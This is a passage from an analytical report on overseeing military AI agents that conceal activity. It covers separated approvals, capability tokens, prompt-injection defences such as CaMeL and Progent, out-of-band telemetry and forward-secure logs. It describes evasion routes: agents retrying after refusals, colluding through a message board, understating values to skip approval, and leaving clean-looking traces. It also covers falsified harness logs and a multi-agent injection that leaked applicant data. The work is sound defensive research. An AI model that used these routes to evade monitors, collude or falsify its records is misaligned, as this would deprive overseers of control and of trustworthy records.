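The main objection to separation of duties for AI is that one agent can approve another's request. Jing quotes Kovrr, a company that analyses cyber risk, as arguing that a human cannot approve his own request but agents can, "by routing through each other". Even without collusion, if the same model proposes and approves, whatever convinced the proposer that a server belongs to the enemy will probably convince the approver too. Agents may also cooperate deliberately, as those that broke into Hugging Face did through their unsanctioned message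 board.

Suppose each of two approvers misses 10% of bad requests. If their errors are independent, both miss a request 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. In general, if each misses a share *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means that the two approvers err independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. At 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of bad requests, so 55 out of 1,000 get through, compared with 10 at a correlation of 0. At a correlation of 1, both miss the same 10%, so the second approver adds nothing.

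An agent can also keep trying after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 10% of the time. At 5.5% per attempt, that rises to about 43%. The gate should therefore count refusals and refer repeated requests to a human. Typed requests make repeats easier to detect, because two requests to delete the same lines look alike however the agent explains them.

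An army could try to reduce the correlation by using models from different developers, but studies of AI models as judges suggest that this helps less than one might hope. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, slightly above the figure in the example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, mostly on how one sentence relates to another. Together they gave about as much information as two independent judges. On one set of questions, the nine were wrong 9.1% of the time when they all agreed, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

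More capable models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Models used as judges also overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, though it tested only two decision models.

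Pairing a leading model with a smaller, openly available one makes their errors more independent. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of such pairs had an average correlation of only 0.07, but the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time. If approvers had the same error rates and correlations, two leading models would both miss about 4.8% of bad requests, and a mixed pair about 3.6%. The mixed pair would be a little safer, but the smaller model would also refuse about a third of legitimate requests. All these studies measured answers to test questions rather than approvals of military acts, and none had an agent searching for a request that both approvers would miss.

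A human approver is less likely than another model to share a model's mistakes. Kohli estimated that panels of people were roughly twice as independent as panels of models. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, who stop paying close attention when it asks permission repeatedly. Users approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, although most of the requests are probably safe.

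According to the website Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's tests stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used these tests to justify making automatic approval the default. Programmers may also be less careful than officers, but an officer who has to approve hundreds of log deletions would probably tire too.

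Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people read a plan more carefully than a long series of single commands. Officers should therefore approve each permission and any unusual acts, and leave routine acts to the gate. Even an alert officer can judge only what he sees, and an agent that writes its own justification may persuade him to approve. The request should include evidence from a source other than the agent, such as the intelligence report that linked an account to the enemy.

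Separate chains of command protect approvers from pressure from above. An approver who works for the commander running the operation has a reason to say yes, so American doctrine already requires deception plans to be approved two levels up. But both chains may rely on the same intelligence report, and if it wrongly identifies a server as the enemy's, both will approve. Secrecy also leaves few people with the necessary clearances, so the same officers may approve one another's operations, with nobody available to rotate in.

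Auditors need the same independence. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that evidence is weaker when the same people or systems control the agents, their logs, the keys and the audit, which puts them all in one trust domain. In its example of an organisation run by agents, the audit agent reports to a "CEO agent". A concealing agent's auditor should instead report to a person outside the unit, because one false belief or intruder could affect both an audit agent and the agent it reports to.

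### Duties that nobody may combine

A small unit may have to give one person several jobs, but three concealment duties must always stay with different parties: choosing whom to hide from, operating the tool and keeping the record.

A party that chooses the audience and operates the tool can label an inspector as an enemy and then deceive him, much as Uber's staff did with Greyball. An accurate record would reveal this, but only afterwards. If the party that operates the tool also holds the record, it can deceive anyone and erase the evidence. The danger is less obvious when one party chooses the audience and holds the record, because someone else carries out the deception. That party can add an inspector to the target list, wait for the operator to deceive him because the list looks valid, and then remove the entry from the record.

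Separation depends on who controls each duty, whatever the organisation chart says. Two agents running the same model should count as one party, and so should two accounts whose passwords the same administrator can reset. Anyone who can replace the gate's software can in effect choose the audience, so that person must not operate the tool or hold the record. The agent should hold none of the three duties. It can suggest a target and ask to use the tool, but an intelligence officer keeps the target list, the executor runs the tool and the inspector general's staff hold the record.

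In an emergency, a commander may have to override the gate, for example to add a target at night without waiting for a second approver. NIST allows overrides when lives or critical missions are at risk, provided that the system audits them. The commander should not be able to use an override to switch off the record, since that would hide the override as well.

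## Concealment tools that cannot touch the audit record

If the executor carried out an approved request using a general deletion program with administrator rights, one wrong address could wipe the inspector's copy of a log instead of the adversary's. Designers can prevent this by building an audit exemption into the tool, so that even an approved request cannot reach the overseers' records or sensors.

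The agent can ask the concealment tool for only a few typed operations, such as removing listed lines from an enemy log, starting a decoy server, or sending a message under a false name that a human has assigned to it. The agent has no general power to delete, hide or impersonate, and the tool has no operation for stopping a sensor or changing an audit entry.

Suppose the agent in the enemy supply network has approval to remove 30 lines from a server's login record. The tool then takes these steps:

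1. It looks up the server and the file in a fixed list of targets that an intelligence officer has signed, and refuses the request if either is missing.
2. It reads the 30 lines and prepares an entry containing them, the time, the server and the approval.
3. It sends the entry to the overseers' record and waits for a signed receipt that includes a hash of the entry.
4. It checks that the receipt matches the entry, and only then deletes the lines.
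5. It adds a second entry stating whether the deletion worked.

The policy gate has already checked that the overseers hold a copy of the lines, but the log may have changed since then, so the tool reads the log again. The tool writes the audit entry from what it finds on the server, because if the agent wrote the entry, it could leave out a line showing that it had visited the wrong machine. The agent's explanation can go in a separate field labeled as a claim.

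The order of these steps matters if the tool crashes. A crash after step 3 leaves the overseers with an entry for a deletion that never happened, which wastes some of an auditor's time. If the tool deleted the lines first and crashed before writing the entry, the overseers might never find out about the deletion.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, offer a way to check the order before an agent starts. Two of them work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Their software maps every path that an agent's plan could take and searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. One of their rules forbids a plan to cut a computer off from the network until it has confirmed the computer's identity. A similar rule for concealment would be:

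A[¬*conceal* U *record*]

Every path through the plan must write a record before it conceals anything. If the software finds a path that breaks this rule, it describes the path to the agent's model, which can repair the plan before any tool runs.

But this formula covers only the first act of concealment. After writing one record, the agent could conceal many other things without recording them and still follow the rule. A plan also shows only that the agent will try to write a record, and the attempt may fail. The tool therefore still has to block each act of concealment until its record has been written.

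### Where to put the exemption

Designers can put the exemption in the tool, in a gateway that the agent's requests pass through, in the operating system, or below it. Below the operating system, it could be in the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, or in a storage device that accepts new entries but has no command for erasing old ones. Fewer people and programs can usually change the exemption at the lower levels, but less information is available there about what an act means.

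| Place | What it can recognise | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The operation, the target and the approval | The tool's developers, and the agent if it can write to the tool's files |
| Gateway | Requests that pass through it, and their destinations | The gateway's administrators |
| Operating system | Which program is writing to which file | The machine's administrators, and any intruder who gains their rights |
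| Below the operating system | Data going to a disk or along a cable | Whoever manages the host machine or its built-in software, or can physically reach it |

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who took over that code with a malicious document might therefore be able to switch off the limits.

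Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, instead put the checks in a separate executor, the only component that can reach the outside world. They also list what fails if an attacker takes over each component. An attacker who controls the agent's own software should be limited to the actions and information that the rules allow. If the attacker takes over the executor, the system loses all control over the agent's actions.

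An army should use at least two layers of protection under different administrators. The concealment tool can check whether a deletion matches its approval, while a separate storage device prevents entries from being erased even if someone has tampered with the tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that the protected boundary must include shared services and indirect routes. An agent with no access to the log server might still reach it through a backup service that both use.

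On an enemy's computer, the army doesn't control the operating system or anything below it, so the exemption can protect only copies of the audit record that have already left the machine.

### The confused deputy

A tool can follow its own rules and still damage the audit record if someone gets it to misuse its authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes this problem in a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder because it kept statistics there. Users could also tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing data.

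A concealment tool is in a similar position. It needs permission to write to the overseers' record, and it lets an agent choose which logs to alter. If the tool used the same rights for both jobs, an agent could name the overseers' record as the log to alter, and the tool would alter it. An agent misled by an enemy might do this in good faith.

AI agents are especially exposed to this problem. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent by default acts as a single user with full access to its tools and data. An attacker who plants text in something the agent reads may therefore gain the same access.

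Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each permit one act on one object. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the file he wanted it to write. He had no token for the billing file, so he could not have made the compiler write to it. The compiler would have used its own token only for the statistics.

For the agent in the supply network, the approval could include a token that allows the tool to remove 30 specified lines from one log, once, before midnight. The token carries a code calculated with a secret key, so the agent can pass it on but cannot alter it or make another. Nobody issues a token for deleting the overseers' record, and the tool's token for that record only allows it to add entries.

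Ma and Schmid use a similar method to protect data. When their agent reads an invoice, it gets a short summary and a reference number. It can ask the executor to send the invoice to an approved address, but it cannot use the number to see the rest of the invoice. Each number works only for a particular user, session and set of destinations.

A capability token doesn't help if an officer issues it for the wrong server. Ma and Schmid tested their system on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks in which planted text tries to redirect an agent. Only 4 of 629 attacks succeeded, and in all four the agent took an allowed type of action on the wrong person or object. An army could have the same problem if its list of enemy accounts included a nurse's account.

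### What CaMeL and Progent achieved

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Progent, apply similar ideas to AI agents, though their purpose is to resist prompt injection, not to limit concealment.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model sees only trusted instructions and writes a program listing the steps to take. The other reads untrusted material but cannot use tools. Planted text can therefore change a value in the program, such as a name or an address, but cannot add a step. CaMeL also labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against its security rules before using a tool. If a concealing agent worked this way, a document on an enemy server could not add the step "wipe the log server".

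*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each of an ordinary agent's tool calls against a set of rules. One rule might allow messages only to Alice, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Separate software, which uses no language model, checks whether a change would permit anything new, and any change that would needs approval. An organisation can also set fixed rules that the rules for a task cannot override, and an army could put its ban on touching audit records there.

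Shi and colleagues report that on AgentDojo 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another set of tests, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. These results assume a careless user who approves every change to the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of them, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed approval.

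Ma and Schmid ran both systems on AgentDojo themselves and got less favourable results for task completion:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.5% | 70.1% | 47.2% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

SecureClaw is their own system, and they had to adapt the other two systems to run them. They ran their main tests on GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. This may put CaMeL at a disadvantage, because it needs a model that can write a correct program. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the drop in completed tasks tended to be smaller with more capable models, though they measured this for their own extension of CaMeL.

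Other evidence also suggests that CaMeL's security can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *MetaPermit* (2026) attributes much of CaMeL's low attack rate in the paper's tests to tasks the agent left unfinished. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack when its security rules were on, but completed far fewer tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), by contrast, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. When *The LLMbda Calculus* tested CaMeL with the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one model. This suggests that protecting a concealing agent's plan isn't enough, and that the tool must also check the target of each act.

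CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give one another work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no additional security rules. One fetched job applicants' details from a database, a coordinator summarised them, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to send the details to an outsider. The first two agents treated the planted instruction as data. But the coordinator put its summary into its instructions to the third agent, which trusted the whole message and emailed the details to the outsider.

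In the wider tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none when agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel. The constructed attack still matters to an army that uses one agent to summarise captured documents and another to conceal things, because text written by an enemy could reach the second agent as an order. The tool should therefore check every target against the signed list, whichever agent sends the request.

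### Sony BMG's hidden files

The Sony BMG case of 2005 shows the risk of a concealment tool that does not check what it is hiding. The record company sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software called XCP on customers' Windows computers. To make itself hard to find and remove, XCP hid every file, folder and running program whose name began with a particular five characters, regardless of who had created it.

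Mark Russinovich, a software engineer, found XCP on his own computer and published his analysis on 31 October 2005. Within two weeks, malicious programs were using the same prefix, so XCP hid them too. Players of the online game World of Warcraft also used XCP to hide cheating software from the game's monitoring program. Sony BMG recalled the discs that November.

Anyone could hide software with XCP by copying a name. An army would make the same mistake if its tool hid everything labelled as a decoy, because an intruder could put that label on his own software. A capability that listed each file by name and by a hash of its contents would not cover an intruder's file.

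XCP also made no exception for the computer's owner, who was in effect its overseer. The owner and the owner's antivirus software got the same false list of files as everyone else. XCP would therefore have failed the two-view condition even if someone had approved every file it hid.

### Answering friends without alerting enemies

An exemption could expose the tool. If the tool hid an agent's files from every program except one with a particular name, an adversary who captured a copy could learn that name and give it to their own scanner. They might also learn to recognise the tool by the files it always leaves alone.

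A list of permitted targets reduces this risk because the copy on the enemy's network doesn't need to name any overseers. If the enemy captures it, he learns what the agent was allowed to alter there, but not where the army keeps its records. The tool still has to send an entry before each act, and the enemy may notice these messages. If the risk of detection is too high, the army should give up the concealment rather than the record.

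Military aircraft similarly need to identify themselves to friends without revealing themselves to enemies. In a system called identification friend or foe, a radar operator sends a radio challenge and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Some early transponders could not distinguish friendly challenges from enemy ones. During the Second World War, British night fighters carried a device called Perfectos that triggered the transponders on German aircraft and homed in on the replies. Modern military systems use cryptography, so a transponder can answer only challenges made with the right key.

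A decoy server could use the same principle. An inspector's device sends it a random number and the time, signed with a private key. The decoy checks the signature with the matching public key and encrypts its reply so that only the inspector can read it. If the signature is wrong, or the decoy has received the number before, it behaves like an ordinary server. The inspector could then test the network as an intruder would and afterwards find out which of the machines he had entered were decoys.

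Inspectors must make challenges with a private key, and decoys must check them with a public one. If they all shared one secret key, an enemy who broke into a single decoy could use its key to identify all the others. The public key can check challenges but not make them, so he could not use a captured decoy's key this way. Intruders look for access meant for friends, however, and one who stole the inspector's private key could still identify every decoy that accepts it. The army should therefore replace keys often, use different keys on each network, limit the number of challenges and record them all.

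A missing reply proves little. A server that doesn't reply may be a decoy that the agent started without permission, just as an aircraft that doesn't reply may be a friendly one with a broken transponder. So the inspector still has to compare the number of machines on the network with the inventory and the register.

### When the agent has a command line

An agent with an ordinary command line doesn't need the concealment tool, because it can type a deletion command itself. Ma and Schmid argue that checking an agent's requests cannot stop it from acting if it can still reach the interface directly. The simplest form of Progent has a similar weakness, because it checks traffic between an agent and its outside tools but does not cover tools built into the agent.

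The army could remove the command line, but an agent meant to break into networks would be much less useful without it. As a compromise, it could give the agent a command line on a disposable machine that holds no passwords for the log servers and has no network route to them. A sandbox would add protection, since Jing found that one stopped most of the attacks that got past the other controls. The agent could still erase its working notes, so a copy of anything the overseers need must leave the machine immediately.

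The objection is strongest when the agent is on an enemy's computer, where it may be able to delete logs without the tool and the army cannot reliably stop it. Overseers must then rely on earlier copies of the logs and on traffic records, which might show an act with no matching log entry. The army should treat an unrecorded deletion as grounds for ending the mission, even if the target was lawful.

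### Testing the exemption before use

Before an agent may use the tool, a team that did not build it should try to make it fail. The most important test is to stop the overseers' record from accepting entries. The testers can fill the record's storage, cut the connection, or return a receipt for a different entry, and then ask the tool to delete something from the target. They can also shut the tool down between steps. They should inspect the target themselves, because the tool's report may be wrong. The tool passes only if everything that disappeared from the target was already in the record.

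Jing ran similar tests with a missing or corrupted rule file, a log that could not accept entries, and badly formed requests. The system refused to act in 87.5% of these cases. Ideally, it would have refused in all of them. An army should not deploy a concealment tool that acts even once without a working record.

The tests can also break. After Jing changed the software, one of the deliberate faults silently stopped taking effect, and the measured refusal rate fell to 81.2% although the system was no less safe. Testers should therefore confirm independently that each fault has taken effect, for example by trying to write to the record themselves.

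Testers should next try to alter protected records through every operation the tool offers and every service it shares with the record. They should run these attacks on a copy of the record that has no connection to the real one, and use the copy's own hashes to check whether anything changed. In one of Jing's experiments, two attacks reached the live system by an unexpected network path and deleted a protected file. A check after each test detected the loss, and Jing restored the file.

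Testers also need to know whether the list of protected records is complete. Ma and Schmid deliberately left some sensitive items unprotected in their system. Sensitive information leaked in 3.6% of attacks when they left 1% of the items unprotected, and in 17.1% when they left 20% unprotected. Wrongly protecting up to 20% of harmless items caused no leaks and had little effect on the number of tasks completed. An army that is unsure whether a log matters to overseers should therefore protect it.

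The tests must include legitimate requests as well, because a broken tool that refuses everything would pass all the others. Ma and Schmid made 25 attempts to get past their executor and 4 legitimate requests, and it handled all 29 correctly. But 25 attempts are too few to show that failures are rare. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that all *n* fail is:

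(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tool that fails in 11% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 25 attempts without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Even then, an adversary may find an attack unlike any the testers tried. The team should repeat the tests whenever someone changes the tool, the record's storage or the connection between them.

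## Recording the agent's actions where it cannot reach

The concealment tool writes an entry before each act, but an agent with command-line access can act without the tool. Overseers therefore also need out-of-band telemetry, an automatic record that the agent cannot read or write.

Most agents' logs don't meet this standard. The harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, usually writes the log as well. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They also made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The log had a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. The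 chain passed the check in all 28 runs because the entries were false when written and were not changed afterwards.

Reading the log closely didn't help much either. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the changes. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

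Logs can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the whole reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left gaps in the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model.

### What the agent asked for and what happened

Even an accurate log of requests may not show what happened. Suppose the agent in the enemy supply network asks to copy a file from the depot's server, but the address it uses now belongs to the hospital. The request log shows a visit to the depot, while a record of network traffic shows a connection to the hospital. If the agent instead asks to enter the hospital's server and the policy gate refuses, the attempt appears only in the request log.

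Dai and colleagues tested the difference by modifying a harness to change a failed software test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the log. Their record of messages between the harness and the model therefore contained the false result. They also recorded every program that ran, including the code it returned to indicate success or failure. That record exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and raised no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

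Overseers need records of both requests and events, and the agent should control neither record. They should still expect the agent to take these records into account when it acts. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a log that agents can add to but cannot read or change, and notes that a malicious agent can still try to leave a clean-looking trace.

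### Where to record

An army can record an agent's actions at several points between the model and the outside world.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, between the agent and its model | Every prompt, reply and requested action | Whether the action happened; calls to any other model |
| Tool gateway, between the agent and its tools | Each tool call, its details and the result | Commands that bypass the gateway; what a program does once it starts |
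| Layer beneath the operating system | The machine's memory, disk writes and network packets | The purpose of an act; events on other machines |
| Network tap, which copies traffic from a cable | Addresses, times and amounts of data, and any unencrypted content | Acts within one machine; encrypted content; traffic on other routes |
| Independent sensor, such as a mail provider's delivery log or a camera | An effect of the act | Usually who caused it and why; anything out of its range |

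The model gateway is the best place to learn what an agent was trying to do. The company that runs the model may also keep a copy of each call. Dai and colleagues retrieved 708 of these copies and found them identical to their own records, so an operator who rewrote his records would risk exposure. On a classified network, the army may run the model itself, so there would be no outside copy to compare.

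The tool gateway records a command but not everything the command sets off. The operating system can record more, but Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that these logs list small steps, such as opening a file, and cannot connect them to what the agent was doing. A recorder beneath the operating system is harder to tamper with, but its data is even harder to interpret.

An agent cannot turn off a network tap from the computer it is using. But the tap reveals little if the agent encrypts its traffic with keys it made itself. The army can force traffic through a proxy that decrypts and records it, and block every other route. Dai and colleagues blocked other routes in 84 runs, and no outside connection succeeded.

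The available capture points depend on where the agent runs. If the model runs at home and sends commands to the enemy's network, the army can use both gateways and tap its own end of the link. If the whole agent runs on the enemy's machines, as the Army's plans for ECHOTRIBBLE seem to require, the army controls none of these points. It has to rely on whatever the agent sends back and on any sensors already monitoring that network.

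### Redpanda's gateways

Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, describe a commercial system that records at both gateways. They work for Redpanda, a data software company, and published the design in May 2026. It carries security information and audit records through channels with three properties:

- **Inaccessible to the agent.** The agent can neither read nor write the channel.
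- **Deterministic.** Fixed settings control the channel. To limit an agent to ten trades an hour, for example, a counter in the gateway blocks the eleventh, whatever the agent has understood.
- **Interoperable.** The channel works across different databases, message systems and models, so the record continues when an agent's work passes from one product to another.

In Redpanda's demonstration, three agents manage clients' investments. One researches the market, one recommends trades and one places the orders. They communicate only through the platform, which attaches an identifier to each step. An auditor can therefore trace an order back to the original research, through any human approval, tool calls and model calls in between. The agents don't write this record, so they cannot leave out a step.

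The platform sends trades above a set value to a human for approval, but the value it checks is the agent's own estimate. Akidau and colleagues say an agent cannot avoid approval by understating the value, because the check comes after the agent has finished. However, they describe no independent figure to compare the estimate with. An agent that understated the value could apparently avoid approval, and the platform would record the false estimate unchanged. A policy gate for concealment would have the same weakness if it relied on the agent to report who owned a server.

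The design treats the agent, its model and its tools as untrusted, and the gateways, message system, record store and administrators as trusted. It also assumes that the administrators have set the rules correctly. That may suit a company whose main worry is its agents, but an army must also consider that the people running an operation may want to hide something, as Uber's managers did with Greyball. Akidau and colleagues call their record "tamper-proof", but they present a vendor's demonstration and report no measurements of attacks on the record.

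### Recording intruders in honeypots

Security researchers faced a similar problem long before AI agents. A honeypot is a computer that defenders set up for intruders to break into, so that they can study what the intruders do. By the early 2000s many intruders encrypted their sessions, so recording network traffic revealed little. The Honeynet Project, a volunteer research group, built Sebek, a module hidden in the core of the honeypot's operating system. After the computer decrypted what the intruder typed, Sebek copied it and sent the copy to another machine in packets that the honeypot's own network tools did not show.

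The intruder could not reach the stored record, but Sebek ran on a machine he controlled. In 2004 Maximillian Dornseif, Thorsten Holz and Christian Klein published ways to detect and disable it. For example, an intruder could detect Sebek by reading data so rapidly that the copies Sebek sent slowed the network.

Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum had already proposed moving the observer outside the machine. In their 2003 method, virtual machine introspection, the computer under observation is a virtual machine, and a program outside it reads its memory. Because the outside program reads raw memory, it needs information about how the operating system arranges its data to identify files and programs. One check in their prototype, Livewire, compared the virtual machine's own list of running programs with the programs found in its memory. A program that appeared only in memory was probably being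 hidden.

Overseers could use the same check to find programs an agent had hidden. The check could fail if the agent escaped from the virtual machine or rearranged the data the observer expected to find. An agent may also know more about the recorder than an intruder in a honeypot did, because its training data could include a description of the design. The record therefore has to be safe even from an agent that knows how the recorder works.

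### Separate storage and one-way links

Control AU-9 in NIST's catalogue is for protecting audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. Its optional enhancements include storing records on a physically separate system, on write-once media, or on a machine whose operating system differs from that of the audited system, so that one software flaw doesn't expose both. Another option is to let only a few administrators manage the logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

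A one-way link, or data diode, can carry records to the separate system that stores them. It is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at the agent's end and only a receiver at the other. The agent cannot use the link to log in to the system or to read or delete records. But it might still flood the system with junk or crash the receiving software with a malformed entry. The receiving software should therefore accept only a simple, fixed format and limit how much data it takes from each source.

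The sender cannot check whether an entry arrived, so it should number the entries and send each one more than once. If the receiver finds a gap in the numbers, at least one entry is missing.

The concealment tool must wait for a signed receipt before it deletes anything, but no receipt can come back through a one-way link. An army could put a small recorder with write-once storage on the agent's side of the link, where the agent can send it entries but cannot control it. The recorder would sign the receipt and then forward the entry. The receipt would prove only that the recorder had the entry. The entry would still be lost if someone destroyed the recorder before it could transmit.

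### Protecting entries that have to wait

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that a machine with a reliable, permanent link can send each log entry immediately, so the log on the machine needs no further protection. Forward-secure logging is for entries that must wait on a machine that someone might take over. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee set out the idea in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey designed a similar scheme.

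The recorder and a verifier elsewhere start with the same secret key, *A*₁. Leaving out the encryption, the recorder takes these steps for entry number *j*, whose content is *D*ⱼ:

1. It hashes the entry together with the previous entry's hash: *Y*ⱼ = H(*Y*ⱼ₋₁, *D*ⱼ).
2. It uses the current key to calculate an authentication code, *Z*ⱼ = MAC(*A*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ), and stores it with the entry. Nobody can produce the right code without the key.
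3. It hashes the key to make the next one: *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ).
4. It erases the old key.

Anyone who has a key can calculate the later keys but not the earlier ones. The verifier keeps *A*₁ and can therefore recreate every key and check every code. In the full scheme, the recorder also encrypts each entry with a key derived from *A*ⱼ, so an enemy who captures the machine cannot read entries made before the capture.

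Suppose a recorder makes five entries, and an intruder takes it over just after it has finished the third and erased *A*₃.

| Entry | Content | Key | What the intruder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent enters the depot's server | *A*₁ | Delete it, but not change it undetected |
| 2 | Agent copies a shipping schedule | *A*₂ | Delete it, but not change it undetected |
| 3 | Agent enters the hospital's server | *A*₃ | Delete it, but not change it undetected |
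| 4 | "Agent idle" (false) | *A*₄ | Write anything |
| 5 | "Agent idle" (false) | *A*₅ | Write anything |

The intruder finds *A*₄ on the machine. If he replaces "hospital" with "depot" in entry 3, he needs *A*₃, which he cannot get from *A*₄, to calculate a new code. If he leaves the old code in place, the verifier hashes *A*₁ twice to get *A*₃ and finds the code doesn't match. But he can use *A*₄ to write a false entry 4 and hash *A*₄ to get *A*₅ for a false entry 5, and the verifier will accept both entries.

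The intruder can also delete everything after entry 2. The two remaining entries are genuine, so their codes match. He cannot write a new entry 3, so the log ends there, but the verifier will notice the deletion only if it expects more entries. It can expect more if the recorder makes an entry at fixed times even when nothing has happened (a heartbeat), or writes a closing record at the end of the mission before erasing the last key. The intruder cannot forge a closing record after entry 2 without *A*₃. However, a missing closing record doesn't prove tampering, because the recorder may have broken down, or an agent may have destroyed both itself and the recorder.

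The recorder must finish each entry before an intruder can interfere. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that many logging systems put events in a queue first, which may give an intruder time to alter the record of the break-in. Their system, Nitro, calculates each entry's code inside the operating system's kernel as soon as the event occurs. It also keeps a running code that covers all entries so far. An intruder who cuts off the end of the log cannot recover the earlier running code that would match what is left, so the verifier can detect the cut.

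These safeguards don't help if the agent controls the recorder from the start. A person who holds a signing key could also sign a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) warns in *NovaFabric* that no later check would detect it.

### Finding events that nobody recorded

A log that nobody has tampered with can still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm an email to a press address, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email was delivered. But the server that issues formal approvals has no record of one for that email. An auditor who read only the agent's log might count the click as an approval. An auditor with all three logs can show that the firm's claim is false, provided that the approval server's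 log is complete.

The auditor should compare the logs in both directions, because an event that appears only in the independent record may have been left out of the agent's log, and one that appears only in the agent's log may be invented. Dai and colleagues wrote software for this comparison and fixed its rules before collecting the records for their main test. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although in 15 of those it did detect missing SWE-agent tool calls. One of the two alterations it missed was in the final tool result of a run. The harness had never sent that result to the model, so it had not passed the point where the researchers recorded messages.

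Both logs need to include details such as the recipient, because the recipient determines whether a concealing agent deceived an enemy or an inspector. Zhao found that a draft internet standard for agents requires a log of the action an agent requested, but not those details.

Sequence numbers can reveal entries lost after the recorder numbered them, but not events it never recorded. NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recording system, captured every expected model call and tool call in its tests. It captured only about 65% of the types of evidence that ten test scenarios required, because it did not yet cover some kinds of event.

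Overseers can look for gaps in the record by planting test events and checking whether they appear. With 60 test events, overseers would have about a 95% chance of catching a recorder that misses a random 5% of events. But an agent that suppresses only the records of forbidden acts would pass a test that used only ordinary acts. Testers should therefore include the acts that someone would most want to hide, such as entering a dummy hospital server. These tests have to look real to the agent, so testers should file a sealed list of them beforehand to let auditors recognise them later as tests.

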